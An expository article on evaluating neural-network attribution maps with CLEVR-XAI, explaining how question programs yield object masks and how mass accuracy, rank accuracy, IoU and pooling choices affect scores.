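# Using visual question answering to test attribution methods: labelled objects as ground truth

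## Attribution maps, rendered scenes and the missing answer key

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in words about a given image. Researchers mostly use it to measure a computer model's visual perception and reasoning. Since 2020 they have also used it to test attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed this use in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They paired computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions that nobody can answer properly without particular objects, and scored each attribution method by how much importance it gave those objects.

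An image classifier is usually a neural network, which passes pixel values through many layers of arithmetic governed by learned numbers (the weights) and outputs a score for each category. Attribution methods need a test bench because nobody can read the reason for a prediction off the weights. An attribution method tries to supply part of that reason by producing an attribution map (also called a heatmap or saliency map), an array of scores in the shape of the image. When the map is laid over the photograph in colour, a bright patch indicates that, according to the method, the output depended on that part of the image.

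### Where the scores come from

The simplest family of attribution methods uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the right map is obvious. If a category's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, each pixel's importance would be the size of its weight. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image I it is roughly one, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient, the rate at which the score S changes as each pixel changes. They use the size of w at each pixel as that pixel's importance and compute the whole map with a single backward pass through the network.

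Variants soon followed, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines several. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which produces cleaner maps.

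A gradient shows which changes would make the image more or less car-like, not which parts of the image count as evidence for a car. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make this objection in favour of a second family of methods, which propagate relevance backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known of these, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method divides the output score layer by layer, giving each unit a share that matches its contribution to the units above. In the strict form of the rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output.

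Class activation maps are coarser. The late layers of an image network hold a stack of small grids, each showing where a pattern, such as part of an object, appears in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen output with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive part. On the networks tested, this produced a map of 14 by 14 cells, which was stretched to fit the image. Grad-CAM's maps were less sharp than those from Guided Backpropagation but more selective. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covered the cat and the map for "dog" covered the dog, while Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both. The chosen output can also be an answer to a question, so the method also works for VQA.

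The last family removes parts of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. This approach is the most direct, but it is slow because each covered patch requires another run of the network.

### Faithful and plausible

These methods can give quite different maps for the same network and image, and there is no obvious way to tell which is right. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) write in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that "there is no ground truth." The maps are needed because we don't already know what mattered to the model.

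Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that judging an explanation by eye measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a model classifies a breast scan as malignant and the attribution map highlights the lesion. A radiologist would find the map convincing, but altering the highlighted region may have little effect on the prediction, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. In that case the map is plausible but unfaithful. Conversely, if the model had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany cancer in its training scans, a faithful map would highlight that feature and make no sense to a doctor.

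Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. The second is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers supplied by people. Such answers reflect assumptions about what the model *should* do, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. The second rule poses a problem for the VQA proposal, whose answer key is based on the objects needed for a *correct* answer.

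Some researchers value plausibility over faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that agreement with human visual perception should take precedence because the maps are for human readers. That is reasonable if the aim is a readable picture. But a plausible map does not help someone trying to catch a network that gets right answers for bad reasons, because the faithful map in that case is the one that looks wrong. Measuring faithfulness is also an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), with different proxy measures giving conclusions that vary by task and model.

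### Earlier checks and their faults

Without ground truth, researchers most often test an attribution map by damaging the image. Samek and colleagues described the general version in 2015. They alter the regions that the map ranks highest, one after another, and rate the map better the faster the model's score falls. Researchers also run the test in the other direction, starting from an empty image and restoring the top-ranked parts first. These tests, called deletion and insertion, are still commonly used to compare new methods, such as the one in *Learn to Rank* (2026).

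Images full of holes are a problem because they are unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was right 76.68% of the time on clean images, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the input with a constant value. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and accuracy had dropped largely because the images were unfamiliar to the original classifier.

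The choice of filler also matters. Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion tests on a breast-scan classifier, scoring each map by the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. With an extreme black filler, the best map scored 0.346, barely better than a random ordering at 0.355. When they hid patches from the network's internal computation, the best maps scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. The same two methods led under every filler, and the differences when they swapped places were well within the error bars. In this study, the filler mostly affected whether the test separated good maps from noise.

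As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch, and measured the drop in accuracy. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one the map describes. If two regions carry the same information, the original network may have relied on one while the new network relies on the other, and even a perfectly faithful map would then score poorly.

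Photographs with labelled objects make it possible to check an attribution map without altering the image or the network. In the pointing game from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the named category. Because photographers tend to put objects in the middle, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on one standard set of test photographs, slightly better than Layer-wise Relevance Propagation on one of the networks (68.1%). Pointing at the centre works less well on more crowded photographs, and it scored only 27.7% on a second collection.

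They do not address the deeper fault, which is that a network may recognise an object by its surroundings. Arras and colleagues recall classifiers that miss a cow when it stands on a beach, and that report a "herd of sheep" on an empty green hillside. Zhang and colleagues show a map for a sink that highlights the faucet. They list it as a failure, and note that the two objects often appear together. But if the network did recognise sinks by their faucets, the scoring penalised a correct map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the general point that people can annotate where a target is, but not what evidence a model relied on, so a faithful map can score poorly whenever the model uses context.

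Another check tests whether attribution maps depend on the network's learned weights, without using the locations of objects. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps that depend on what the network learned should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights were gone. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training.

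Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the earlier verdict against Guided Backpropagation depended on the test images. When an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. So they built images that also contained an object irrelevant to the label. In one set they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these images the Guided Backpropagation map changed with the network, and in the examples they show it highlighted the espresso. They could call that map correct only because they had designed the task so that the network had to use one kind of object and ignore the other to reach high accuracy.

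### Scenes with a complete record

VQA already had many tasks designed with similar care. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* because they worried that models could cheat. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it. Similarly, if most training questions about what covers the ground come with pictures of snow, a model can often be right by answering "snow" without using the picture.

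CLEVR's images leave little room for such guesses. Each one shows three to ten objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. Each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. The software first generates a scene graph, a complete record of the objects and their attributes, positions and relations (left of, right of, behind, in front of), and then renders the image from it. The dataset has 100,000 images and about a million questions.

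Software also generates the questions. Each has a question program, a sequence of simple operations that computes the true answer from the scene graph. For "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the sphere, finds everything to the right of it, keeps the cube among them, and reads off its colour. Each step returns a definite result, so a record of the steps also lists the objects used to reach the answer. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) used such records to write explanations in words for *CLEVR-X*, and Arras and colleagues turned the program's objects into masks for scoring attribution maps.

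Salewski and colleagues sort the possible answers into yes or no, whole numbers from 0 to 10, and attribute values. That makes 2 + 11 + 15 = 28 possible answers, so a model can treat the task as 28-way classification, and an attribution method built for classifiers needs little adaptation.

Johnson and colleagues also rejected questions with no single answer, such as the one about the cube when several cubes stand to the right of the sphere. They rejected "degenerate" questions too, such as the same one when the scene holds only one cube, because a model could ignore the sphere and still be right. They then balanced the answers within each family of similar questions. A model that received only the words named the right colour about 12.5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours.

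Visual question answering (VQA) can test whether an attribution method's maps depend on the question, because each image comes with many questions and different questions need different objects. "How many cylinders are there?" and "What material is the small blue cube?" should produce different maps of the same scene. An edge detector, or any other method that ignores the question, would produce the same map for both. Arras and colleagues argue that photograph classifiers offer no such contrast, because they process every important feature in much the same way until the final layer, whatever the category. In a VQA model, the question alters the processing earlier. The test by Arras and colleagues also avoids several faults of older tests. The images are intact, the network is the one the map describes, the objects are placed at random so that always highlighting the centre scores poorly,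 and the background is the same in every scene.

The evaluation does not normally test whether an object mattered to the model, for example by removing a blue cube to see if the answer changes. The question is designed so that the correct answer depends on the cube, and when the model answers correctly, evaluators count the cube as something the model used. The scene graph and the question program prove that the correct answer depends on the cube, but they contain no information about the model, so its use of the cube is only an inference.

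## How a question's program labels the objects its answer needs

A question's program processes many objects on the way to its answer, and whoever builds the ground truth must decide which of them are answer-relevant. The pixels those objects cover form the mask against which evaluators score an attribution map. Choosing the objects is harder than drawing the mask, but people can judge the choice without a neural network because it depends only on the question and the scene.

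The dataset began with simple questions, each about a single object, in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020). Arras, Osman and Samek then added complex questions and renamed the dataset CLEVR-XAI. A journal version followed in 2022.

### Two renders of every scene

The original CLEVR release does not record which pixels belong to which object, so the team used CLEVR's software to generate 10,000 new images and rendered each scene twice. One render is the ordinary picture, with lighting and shadows. For the other, they switched the lights off and gave each object a different flat colour, so the pixels of each colour form a mask of one object's visible part.

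The masks leave out shadows. Osman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use a shadow to work out an object's shape, but they preferred realistic lighting to a more artificial toy world. The masks are also slightly too large. The network they tested takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, so CLEVR's 320 by 480 images had to be shrunk, which blurs the edges. They shrank the masks the same way and kept every pixel that still held any trace of the object. The extra border matters most for small targets, the smallest of which covers 40 of the shrunken image's 16,384 pixels.

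The team drew four simple questions per image, one each about an object's shape, colour, size and material, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" After they discarded the ill-posed ones, 39,761 remained. Each question has one target object, whose pixels form the Single Object mask. The mask averages 428 pixels, or 2.6% of the image.

These labels are hard to dispute. If the tiny cyan sphere were rubber instead of metal, the true answer would change, whereas changing any other object would either leave the answer the same or make the question ambiguous. But a model can sometimes answer correctly without identifying the sphere. If CLEVR's two materials are equally likely, all the objects in a three-object scene share one material a quarter of the time, so a model could get the answer from any of them.

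CLEVR's question generator produced the 100,000 complex questions, ten per image. About 36% ask for an attribute, 24% ask for a count, 18% compare attributes, 13% ask whether something exists and 9% compare two counts. Their programs have 2 to 24 operations, with an average of 11.1. A question with that many operations may involve several objects in different roles. Osman and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no unique way how to define the relevant objects," so they made several masks instead of one.

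### From operations to masks

Every question-specific mask for a complex question comes from a trace, the record of what each operation in the program returned. The masks consist of the objects that operations returned. Some operations instead return a number, an attribute, or a yes or no. The team ignored the opening operation, "scene", which always returns everything in the image.

The narrowest mask, Unique, contains the output of every "unique" operation in the program. As Johnson and colleagues define it, "unique" takes a set with exactly one member and returns that member. If the set is empty or has several members, the operation raises an error and flags the question as ill-posed. It corresponds to the word "the" in "the metal sphere".

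For the Unique First-non-empty mask, the software works backwards from the answer and takes the first non-empty set of objects. If the program forks before the software finds one, it searches both branches and combines the results. It then adds the objects in the Unique mask. The Union mask contains every object that any operation other than "scene" returned. The All Objects mask contains every object in the image, whatever the question. Each of these masks includes all the objects in the narrower ones.

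| Mask | Questions that have it | Objects, on average | Pixels, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Object (simple questions) | 39,761 | 1 | 428 |
| Unique | 89,873 | 2.0 | 837 |
| Unique First-non-empty | 99,786 | 2.5 | 1,042 |
| Union | 99,786 | 4.8 | 1,958 |
| All Objects (complex questions) | 100,000 | 6.5 | 2,650 |

The Union mask is not very selective. It includes 4.8 of the 6.5 objects in an average scene, so a map that spread importance evenly over all objects, regardless of the question, would put roughly three quarters of that importance inside the mask.

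### One question, three answer keys

Take a scene with five objects:

- (a) a large red metal cube
- (b) a small red rubber cube
- (c) a small blue metal sphere
- (d) a large blue rubber cylinder
- (e) a small grey metal cylinder

The question is "Is there anything else the same size as the metal sphere?" Its program has six operations.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | a, b, c, d, e |
| keep the metal objects | a, c, e |
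| keep the spheres | c |
| unique | c |
| find the others of the same size | b, e |
| does any exist? | yes |

The Unique mask is {c}, the sphere that the question mentions. The first non-empty set back from the answer "yes" is {b, e}, the two other small objects, so the Unique First-non-empty mask is {b, c, e}. The Union mask is {a, b, c, e}, which excludes only d because it is neither metal nor small.

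The large red cube a is neither the sphere nor a match for it. It is in the Union mask because the program filters for metal objects before it filters for spheres. If the two filters were swapped, the first would return {c}, the answer would be the same, and a would not be in the mask. So the Union label depends partly on the order in which CLEVR's designers happened to write the filters.

### Asking what would change the answer

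One can also define relevance counterfactually, so that an object matters if the true answer would have been different without it. Removing either b or e leaves the other, which is the same size as the sphere, so the answer stays "yes". It becomes "no" only if both are removed. Removing a or d makes no difference. Removing c leaves no metal sphere, so the "unique" operation fails and there is no true answer to compare with the old one. Since no single removal turns "yes" into "no", a key based on single removals would be empty.

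Altering an object instead of removing it doesn't help much. If the sphere were large, it would match a and d instead of b and e, and the answer would still be "yes". The sphere is the only object that every mask contains, but its size is irrelevant in this scene. CLEVR has only two sizes, and one of the two cubes is large and the other small, so anyone who sees the cubes can answer "yes" without looking at the sphere.

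The problem with single removals is well known in the theory of causation. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider an election won 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result by voting the other way, so on the simple counterfactual test nobody's vote caused the victory. Building on earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, they allow other background changes first, called contingencies. If five voters had backed the loser instead, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Roughly, something is a cause if it becomes decisive under some contingency, and its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make it decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

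Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) applied these ideas to databases, which closely parallel question programs, in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. In their example, a user with Tim Burton in mind queries the genres of all films by directors with the surname Burton, and is surprised to find "Musical" among the results. The lineage of that result, the database version of a trace, is all the records from which the database derived it. It has ten entries, some of them about Humphrey Burton, a lesser-known director who specialised in musicals. Because the causes are usually only part of the lineage, Meliou and colleagues treat lineage as a first step and then rank the causes by responsibility. *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's one musical, gets 1/3, since one would have to remove two other directors from the database before the result depended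 on that film. Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* gets 1/5.

The same formula gives graded labels for the five-object scene. If removal is the only permitted change, b and e each get 1/2, because one must be removed before removing the other changes the answer. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) assigns the same value to database records that back each other up in this way. Objects a and d get 0. The sphere has no value until someone decides how to handle a question with no referent. One option is to follow Meliou and colleagues, who let the user declare some records to be fixed background that cannot count as causes.

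Allowing changes of size as well changes the result again. Enlarging the sphere and removing d makes the answer depend on a alone, so a gets 1/3. By similar steps c and d also get 1/3, so all five objects are causes. Chockler and Halpern discuss ruling out "unreasonable" contingencies, but for cubes and spheres at random positions it is hard to see why a larger sphere would be less reasonable than a missing cylinder.

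The main difficulty with such labels is agreeing on the permitted changes. Computing the labels would be feasible, because a scene of ten objects has only 1,024 possible subsets and software could run the question program on every one. This holds even though Meliou and colleagues prove that, for some database queries, there is probably no efficient way to calculate responsibility.

Johnson and colleagues shortened the program instead of changing the scene. They removed operations to find the smallest program that still gave the right answer for a given image. For example, if both cubes in a scene are brown, "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" can be shortened to "What color is the cube?" The shortened question leaves out the cylinder, although the Unique mask would include it. When they tested models on questions about attributes, error rates rose with the length of the shortened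 program but seemed unaffected by the length of the full program. This suggests that answering a question takes less work than the full program implies, though it is only indirect evidence about which objects the models used.

This pruning can also go too far. It reduces the question about the metal sphere to "Is there anything?", whose answer is also "yes". Getting the same answer in one scene is therefore too weak a test of what a question needs.

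### Two red cubes and no green ones

One red cube is enough to answer "yes" to "Are there any red cubes?", but the masks label both red cubes in the scene. The program keeps the red objects, then the cubes, gets {a, b} both times, and returns "yes". The question has no "the", so it has no Unique mask, and its First-non-empty and Union masks are both {a, b}. A model that stops at the first red cube it finds would still be right, and a faithful map for that model would be bright on one cube and dark on the other. How much this would lower the map's score depends on the scoring formula.

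Researchers have met the same problem when testing explanations of graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links. They plant a small pattern in a graph and check whether the explanation method finds it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists redundant evidence among the pitfalls of this test, because a method shouldn't be expected to recover the whole pattern if part of it is enough for the right output. Shrinking the key to one of the cubes would not solve the problem. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that when several explanations are equally correct, comparing a method's output with only one of them can make the method look weaker than it is. A fair key for this question would accept either cube or both, which a single mask cannot express.

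Questions whose correct answer is "no" are harder to label. Nothing in the scene is green, so for "Are there any green cubes?" every operation after "scene" returns an empty set, and the masks are empty too. Removing objects could not change this answer, but painting a or b green would, and so would placing a green cube on bare floor. In that sense the answer depends on the whole image, including the grey background, which Osman and colleagues otherwise treat as uninformative. Meliou and colleagues explain a missing result in a database query by pointing to the absent records that would have produced it. An attribution method can't do the same for an image, because an absent cube has no pixels to highlight.

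A model may also answer "no" without surveying the image. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network that had to distinguish graphs containing a house shape from graphs containing a cycle. It learned only what a house is and classified everything else as a cycle. When a network gives an answer by default, no part of the input should count as important. Similarly, a VQA model might answer "no" unless it detects a green cube. The right map for a correct "no" might therefore cover the whole image for one model and be blank for another.

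The mask rules don't treat all "no" answers alike, either. "Are there any red spheres?" also has the answer "no", but the filter for red returns {a, b} before the filter for spheres returns nothing. The backward search skips the empty set and stops at {a, b}, so the mask consists of two cubes. Checking the shape of each red object is a sensible way to answer, but so is checking the colour of each sphere, and the mask leaves out the only sphere in the scene. If the program filtered for spheres first, the mask would be {c}.

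Near misses of this kind help explain why empty masks are rare. Existence questions make up 13% of the complex set, and in CLEVR about half of them have the answer "no", which comes to several thousand questions. Yet according to the *CLEVR-XAI* release page, only 214 of the 100,000 complex questions lack a First-non-empty or Union mask. For the rest, an earlier step in the program returned at least one object, and the software labelled it.

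Absence is easier to express in a sentence than in a mask. CLEVR-X, a dataset by Salewski and colleagues, has about 3.6 million written explanations for 850,000 question-image pairs. When a trace is empty, the software writes a sentence such as "There is no red cube." When a later operation narrows an earlier set of objects, the explanation mentions only the narrower set. By that rule, an explanation for the question about the metal sphere would mention b, c and e but not a, which matches the First-non-empty mask.

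Salewski and colleagues tested their explanations by showing paid online workers a full explanation next to a version with at least one object removed, and asking them to choose the complete one. The workers chose correctly 92% of the time overall, from 100% on the easiest questions to 77% on those that compare two counts. This is good evidence that people can follow the explanations, but not that every object in them was necessary. If a scene had two red cubes and the question were "Are there any red cubes?", an explanation mentioning only one of them would count as incomplete in this study, even though it fully justifies the answer.

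### Counting, "or" and the questions left out

The trace and the counterfactual mostly agree on counting questions. For "How many red things are there?" the trace gives {a, b}, and removing either cube changes the answer from 2 to 1. The answer also depends on the absence of a third red object, which no mask can show.

Comparing two counts is more complicated. "Are there fewer cubes than metal things?" compares two cubes (a and b) with three metal things (a, c and e), so the answer is "yes" and the trace labels all four objects. Removing c or e leaves two of each and changes the answer to "no". The answer stays "yes" after removing b, which leaves one cube and three metal things, or a, which leaves one cube and two metal things. A counterfactual key would therefore contain only c and e, although anyone who answers by counting has to look at a and b as well.

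With "or", redundancy can arise inside a single object. The answer to "How many things are either small cylinders or metal things?" is 3, because the "or" operation in CLEVR merges the two sets, here {e} and {a, c, e}. The small metal cylinder e qualifies twice. It would still count if it were rubber or large, but not if it were both. A reader who takes "either ... or" to exclude things that are both would leave e out and answer 2. Salewski and colleagues describe these questions as exclusive, but the program behind them uses an inclusive "or".

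An example from Osman and colleagues shows how much the masks can differ on such a question. One branch of the program starts by selecting large objects and the other by selecting green ones, and further filtering leaves a single large purple cube. The First-non-empty mask contains only that cube, and there is no Unique mask. The Union mask also includes a second large cube and a small green cylinder, both of which the program had filtered out.

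Osman and colleagues left many of the awkward cases out of their comparison of attribution methods. They kept only questions that their model answered correctly. They dropped every complex question that involves counting, because the model's accuracy on those types ranged from 72.2% to 93.0%, compared with at least 94.2% on all other types. They also dropped existence questions whose true answer is "no", reasoning that no object in the scene matches such an answer. Counting questions make up 33% of the complex questions and those with a true "no" answer perhaps another 6 or 7%, so about 60% were left before they removed the ones the model got wrong.

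The counting questions were dropped for a practical reason unrelated to the quality of the labels. This excluded questions like "How many red things are there?", where removing any labelled object changes the true answer.

A question that lacks a mask has no score for that mask. The Unique mask is missing most often, for 10,127 complex questions. These must all be existence questions, counts or comparisons of counts, because the operations that read an attribute accept only a single object and so need a "unique" step before them. Once the counts and the "no" answers are excluded, only existence questions with the answer "yes" can lack a Unique mask. One example is "Are there any red cubes?", which stays in the test with both cubes as its key. The exclusions therefore deal with absent objects much more thoroughly than with redundant ones.

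Scoring a map against one of these masks assumes a view of how a question should be answered. The Unique mask includes only the objects the question singles out, so for the question about the metal sphere it leaves out b and e, the two objects that match the sphere. The Union mask includes any object that passed a filter, even if the next filter discarded it. A counterfactual key does not depend on the order of the filters, but it needs a list of permitted changes, and where evidence is redundant it gives fractions instead of a yes or no for each object.

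The First-non-empty mask is a reasonable compromise. For the question about the metal sphere, it contains the objects a person would probably mention to justify the answer, so it is a good standard for whether an explanation is plausible. Using it to judge whether an explanation is faithful assumes that the model located the sphere, determined its size and searched for a match. A model could be equally correct by detecting one large cube and one small cube and inferring that the sphere must match one of them. A faithful map of that model would highlight a and b, but scoring it against the mask would count the importance on a as an error.

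## Scoring an attribution map against the labelled objects

Given a mask, one can grade an attribution map by how much of its importance falls inside. Arras and colleagues proposed two measures, one that uses the size of the scores and one that uses only their order:

mass accuracy = R_within / R_total

rank accuracy = |P ∩ G| / K

G is the set of pixels in the mask, and K is the number of pixels in G. R_total is the sum of the scores of all N pixels in the image, and R_within is the sum for the pixels in G. P is the set of the K pixels with the highest scores, and |P ∩ G| is the number of those in the mask.

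For example, an image might have ten pixels, three of them in the mask. The mask pixels score 5, 2 and 0. One of the seven pixels outside scores 3, and the rest score 0. All the scores sum to 10 and those in the mask sum to 7, so mass accuracy is 0.70. K is 3, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2. Two of these belong to mask pixels, so rank accuracy is 2/3.

If the outside score rises from 3 to 30, mass accuracy falls to 7/37, or about 0.19. Rank accuracy stays at 2/3 because the same three pixels still have the highest scores.

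A few extreme values can therefore ruin a map's mass accuracy without affecting its rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from question to question than rank accuracy, which they explain by such outliers. Rank accuracy has the opposite weakness. If every pixel inside the mask scored 1 and every pixel outside scored 0.9, rank accuracy would be a perfect 1 even though two thirds of the importance lay outside the mask.

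### Full coverage or a single hit

Tests on labelled photographs often use intersection over union (IoU). The evaluator keeps the pixels whose attribution is above some threshold, counts how many of them lie in the object's mask, and divides by the number of pixels that are in either region. A perfect score requires the highlighted region to match the object exactly. The pointing game checks only whether the pixel with the highest attribution is in the mask.

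The table compares all four measures on versions of the ten-pixel image. For IoU, the highlighted region is the three highest-scoring pixels.

| Scores in the mask | Scores outside | Mass | Rank | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 3, rest 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | hit |
| 5, 2, 0 | 30, rest 0 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.50 | miss |
| 9.8, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, rest 0 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.20 | hit |
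| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 each | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | hit |

Arras and colleagues object to IoU because a network may recognise an object from part of its surface. They write that neither of their own measures requires the map to fill the object's outline. That is true of mass accuracy, as the third row shows, but not of rank accuracy. P and G contain the same number of pixels, so rank accuracy reaches 1 only if every pixel in the mask outranks every pixel outside it.

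When the highlighted region has as many pixels as the mask, IoU is rank accuracy on another scale. If rank accuracy is r, IoU is r/(2 − r), so a rank accuracy of 2/3 gives an IoU of 1/2. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies attribution methods to disturbances in electrical power signals, pairs mass accuracy with an IoU of this kind. The pairing is sensible, but it is equivalent to using the two measures from Arras and colleagues, mass accuracy and rank accuracy.

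*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare maps with masks marking the known positions of synthetic shapes. Cosine similarity treats the map and the mask as vectors and measures the angle between them. It takes the size of the scores into account, but it is lower when the map covers only part of the mask. A map with all its importance on one of three mask pixels would have a mass accuracy of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.58.

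### The floor

The baseline for an uninformative map is K/N, the mask's share of the image, which is 0.30 in the ten-pixel example. A map that gives every pixel the same score has this mass accuracy, and a random ranking of the pixels has this rank accuracy on average. A map that highlights the wrong places can score lower.

For the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, the floor averages about 0.026. It is 0.012 for small targets, 0.041 for large ones and 0.12 for the Union mask. A more demanding baseline is a method that finds the objects but ignores the question, spreading its importance evenly over all of them. It would have a mass accuracy of roughly 0.16 on the simple questions.

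Some tests that work without a mask can reward an uninformative map. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map of all ones gets the best possible result, because it leaves the image unchanged. On mass accuracy, the same map would score K/N, the fraction of the image's pixels that lie inside the mask.

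Scores from different datasets can mislead if the floor is left out. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured rank accuracy for 11 models on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. These are their results for Integrated Gradients:

| Images | Average share of the image in the mask | Rank accuracy across the 11 models |
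|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.328–0.358 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.201–0.235 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 |

Cedro and Chlebus report that the pet photographs gave the highest scores. But the pets also fill the most space, and a score of 0.35 is not much better than chance when the mask covers 30% of the image. On a typical simple question in CLEVR-XAI, 0.35 would be about 13 times the chance level.

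*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports random baselines next to its results. It applies mass accuracy to text, where the "mask" is the subject of a verb and the task is to choose the verb's singular or plural form. The best method scored 0.367 on the language model GPT2-small, compared with 0.151 for random scores, and 0.260 on a version of BERT, compared with 0.040. The BERT score was lower but further above chance in relative terms. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.152 on GPT2-small, which is no better than random.

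### From three colour channels to one

Several of the evaluator's choices affect the results, starting with how to handle colour. The network receives a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and most attribution methods return a score for each of the three. A mask applies to whole pixels, so the evaluator must combine the three scores into one, a step called pooling.

Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to do this and tried ten. Six combine the three values directly, and the other four are variants that first set negative values to zero. The choice can reverse the order of two pixels, as four of the ten show here:

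| Pooling | Pixel with scores 4, −3, 0 | Pixel with scores 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a negative total set to 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 25 | 12 |
| Sum of squares of the positive values only | 16 | 12 |

Each method used whichever pooling gave it the highest score. For rank accuracy, taking the largest absolute value was best for every method that needed pooling. For mass accuracy, the two poolings that square the scores were best.

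Squaring makes high scores count for more. In the ten-pixel example, it raises mass accuracy from 0.70 to 29/38, or 0.76, without changing the order of the pixels. For the plain gradient method, the best variant squared the gradient and the best pooling then squared the result, so mass accuracy was computed from fourth powers. In the example, fourth powers would raise mass accuracy to 0.89. Raising scores to a power also makes a stray peak reduce mass accuracy more. With the outside score at 30, squaring cuts it from 0.19 to 0.03.

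When pooling squares the scores, a high mass accuracy can mean that a map's strongest peaks are on the object, even if much of the unsquared importance is elsewhere. Grad-CAM's map has only one channel and no negative values, so it was not pooled and its scores were not squared.

### Positive and negative scores

Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the chosen answer. Mass accuracy can't be computed directly from these scores. If the outside pixel in the example scored −3 instead of 3, the formula would give 7/4, but a share can't exceed 1. The evaluator can either discard negative scores or ignore their signs. Suppose the mask pixels score 5, −2 and 0, and the outside pixel scores 3. Discarding the negative score gives 5/8, or about 0.63, while ignoring its sign gives 7/10, or 0.70.

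Ignoring signs is reasonable if the aim is to find out which objects the model used, since the model also takes evidence against an answer into account. Cedro and Chlebus object that this treats counter-evidence as support. They propose Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive importance inside the mask and the share of negative importance outside it.

This measure did not separate good maps from bad ones in Cedro and Chlebus's own experiments. Random signed scores give 0.5, and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every model and dataset. They acknowledge that the measure is not very informative for such methods. They consider it more informative for Grad-CAM, whose scores on pets (0.155 to 0.225) they compare with a baseline of 0. But a uniform positive map would score half the mask's share of the image, or about 0.15, so the lowest Grad-CAM scores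 are barely higher than a uniform map's.

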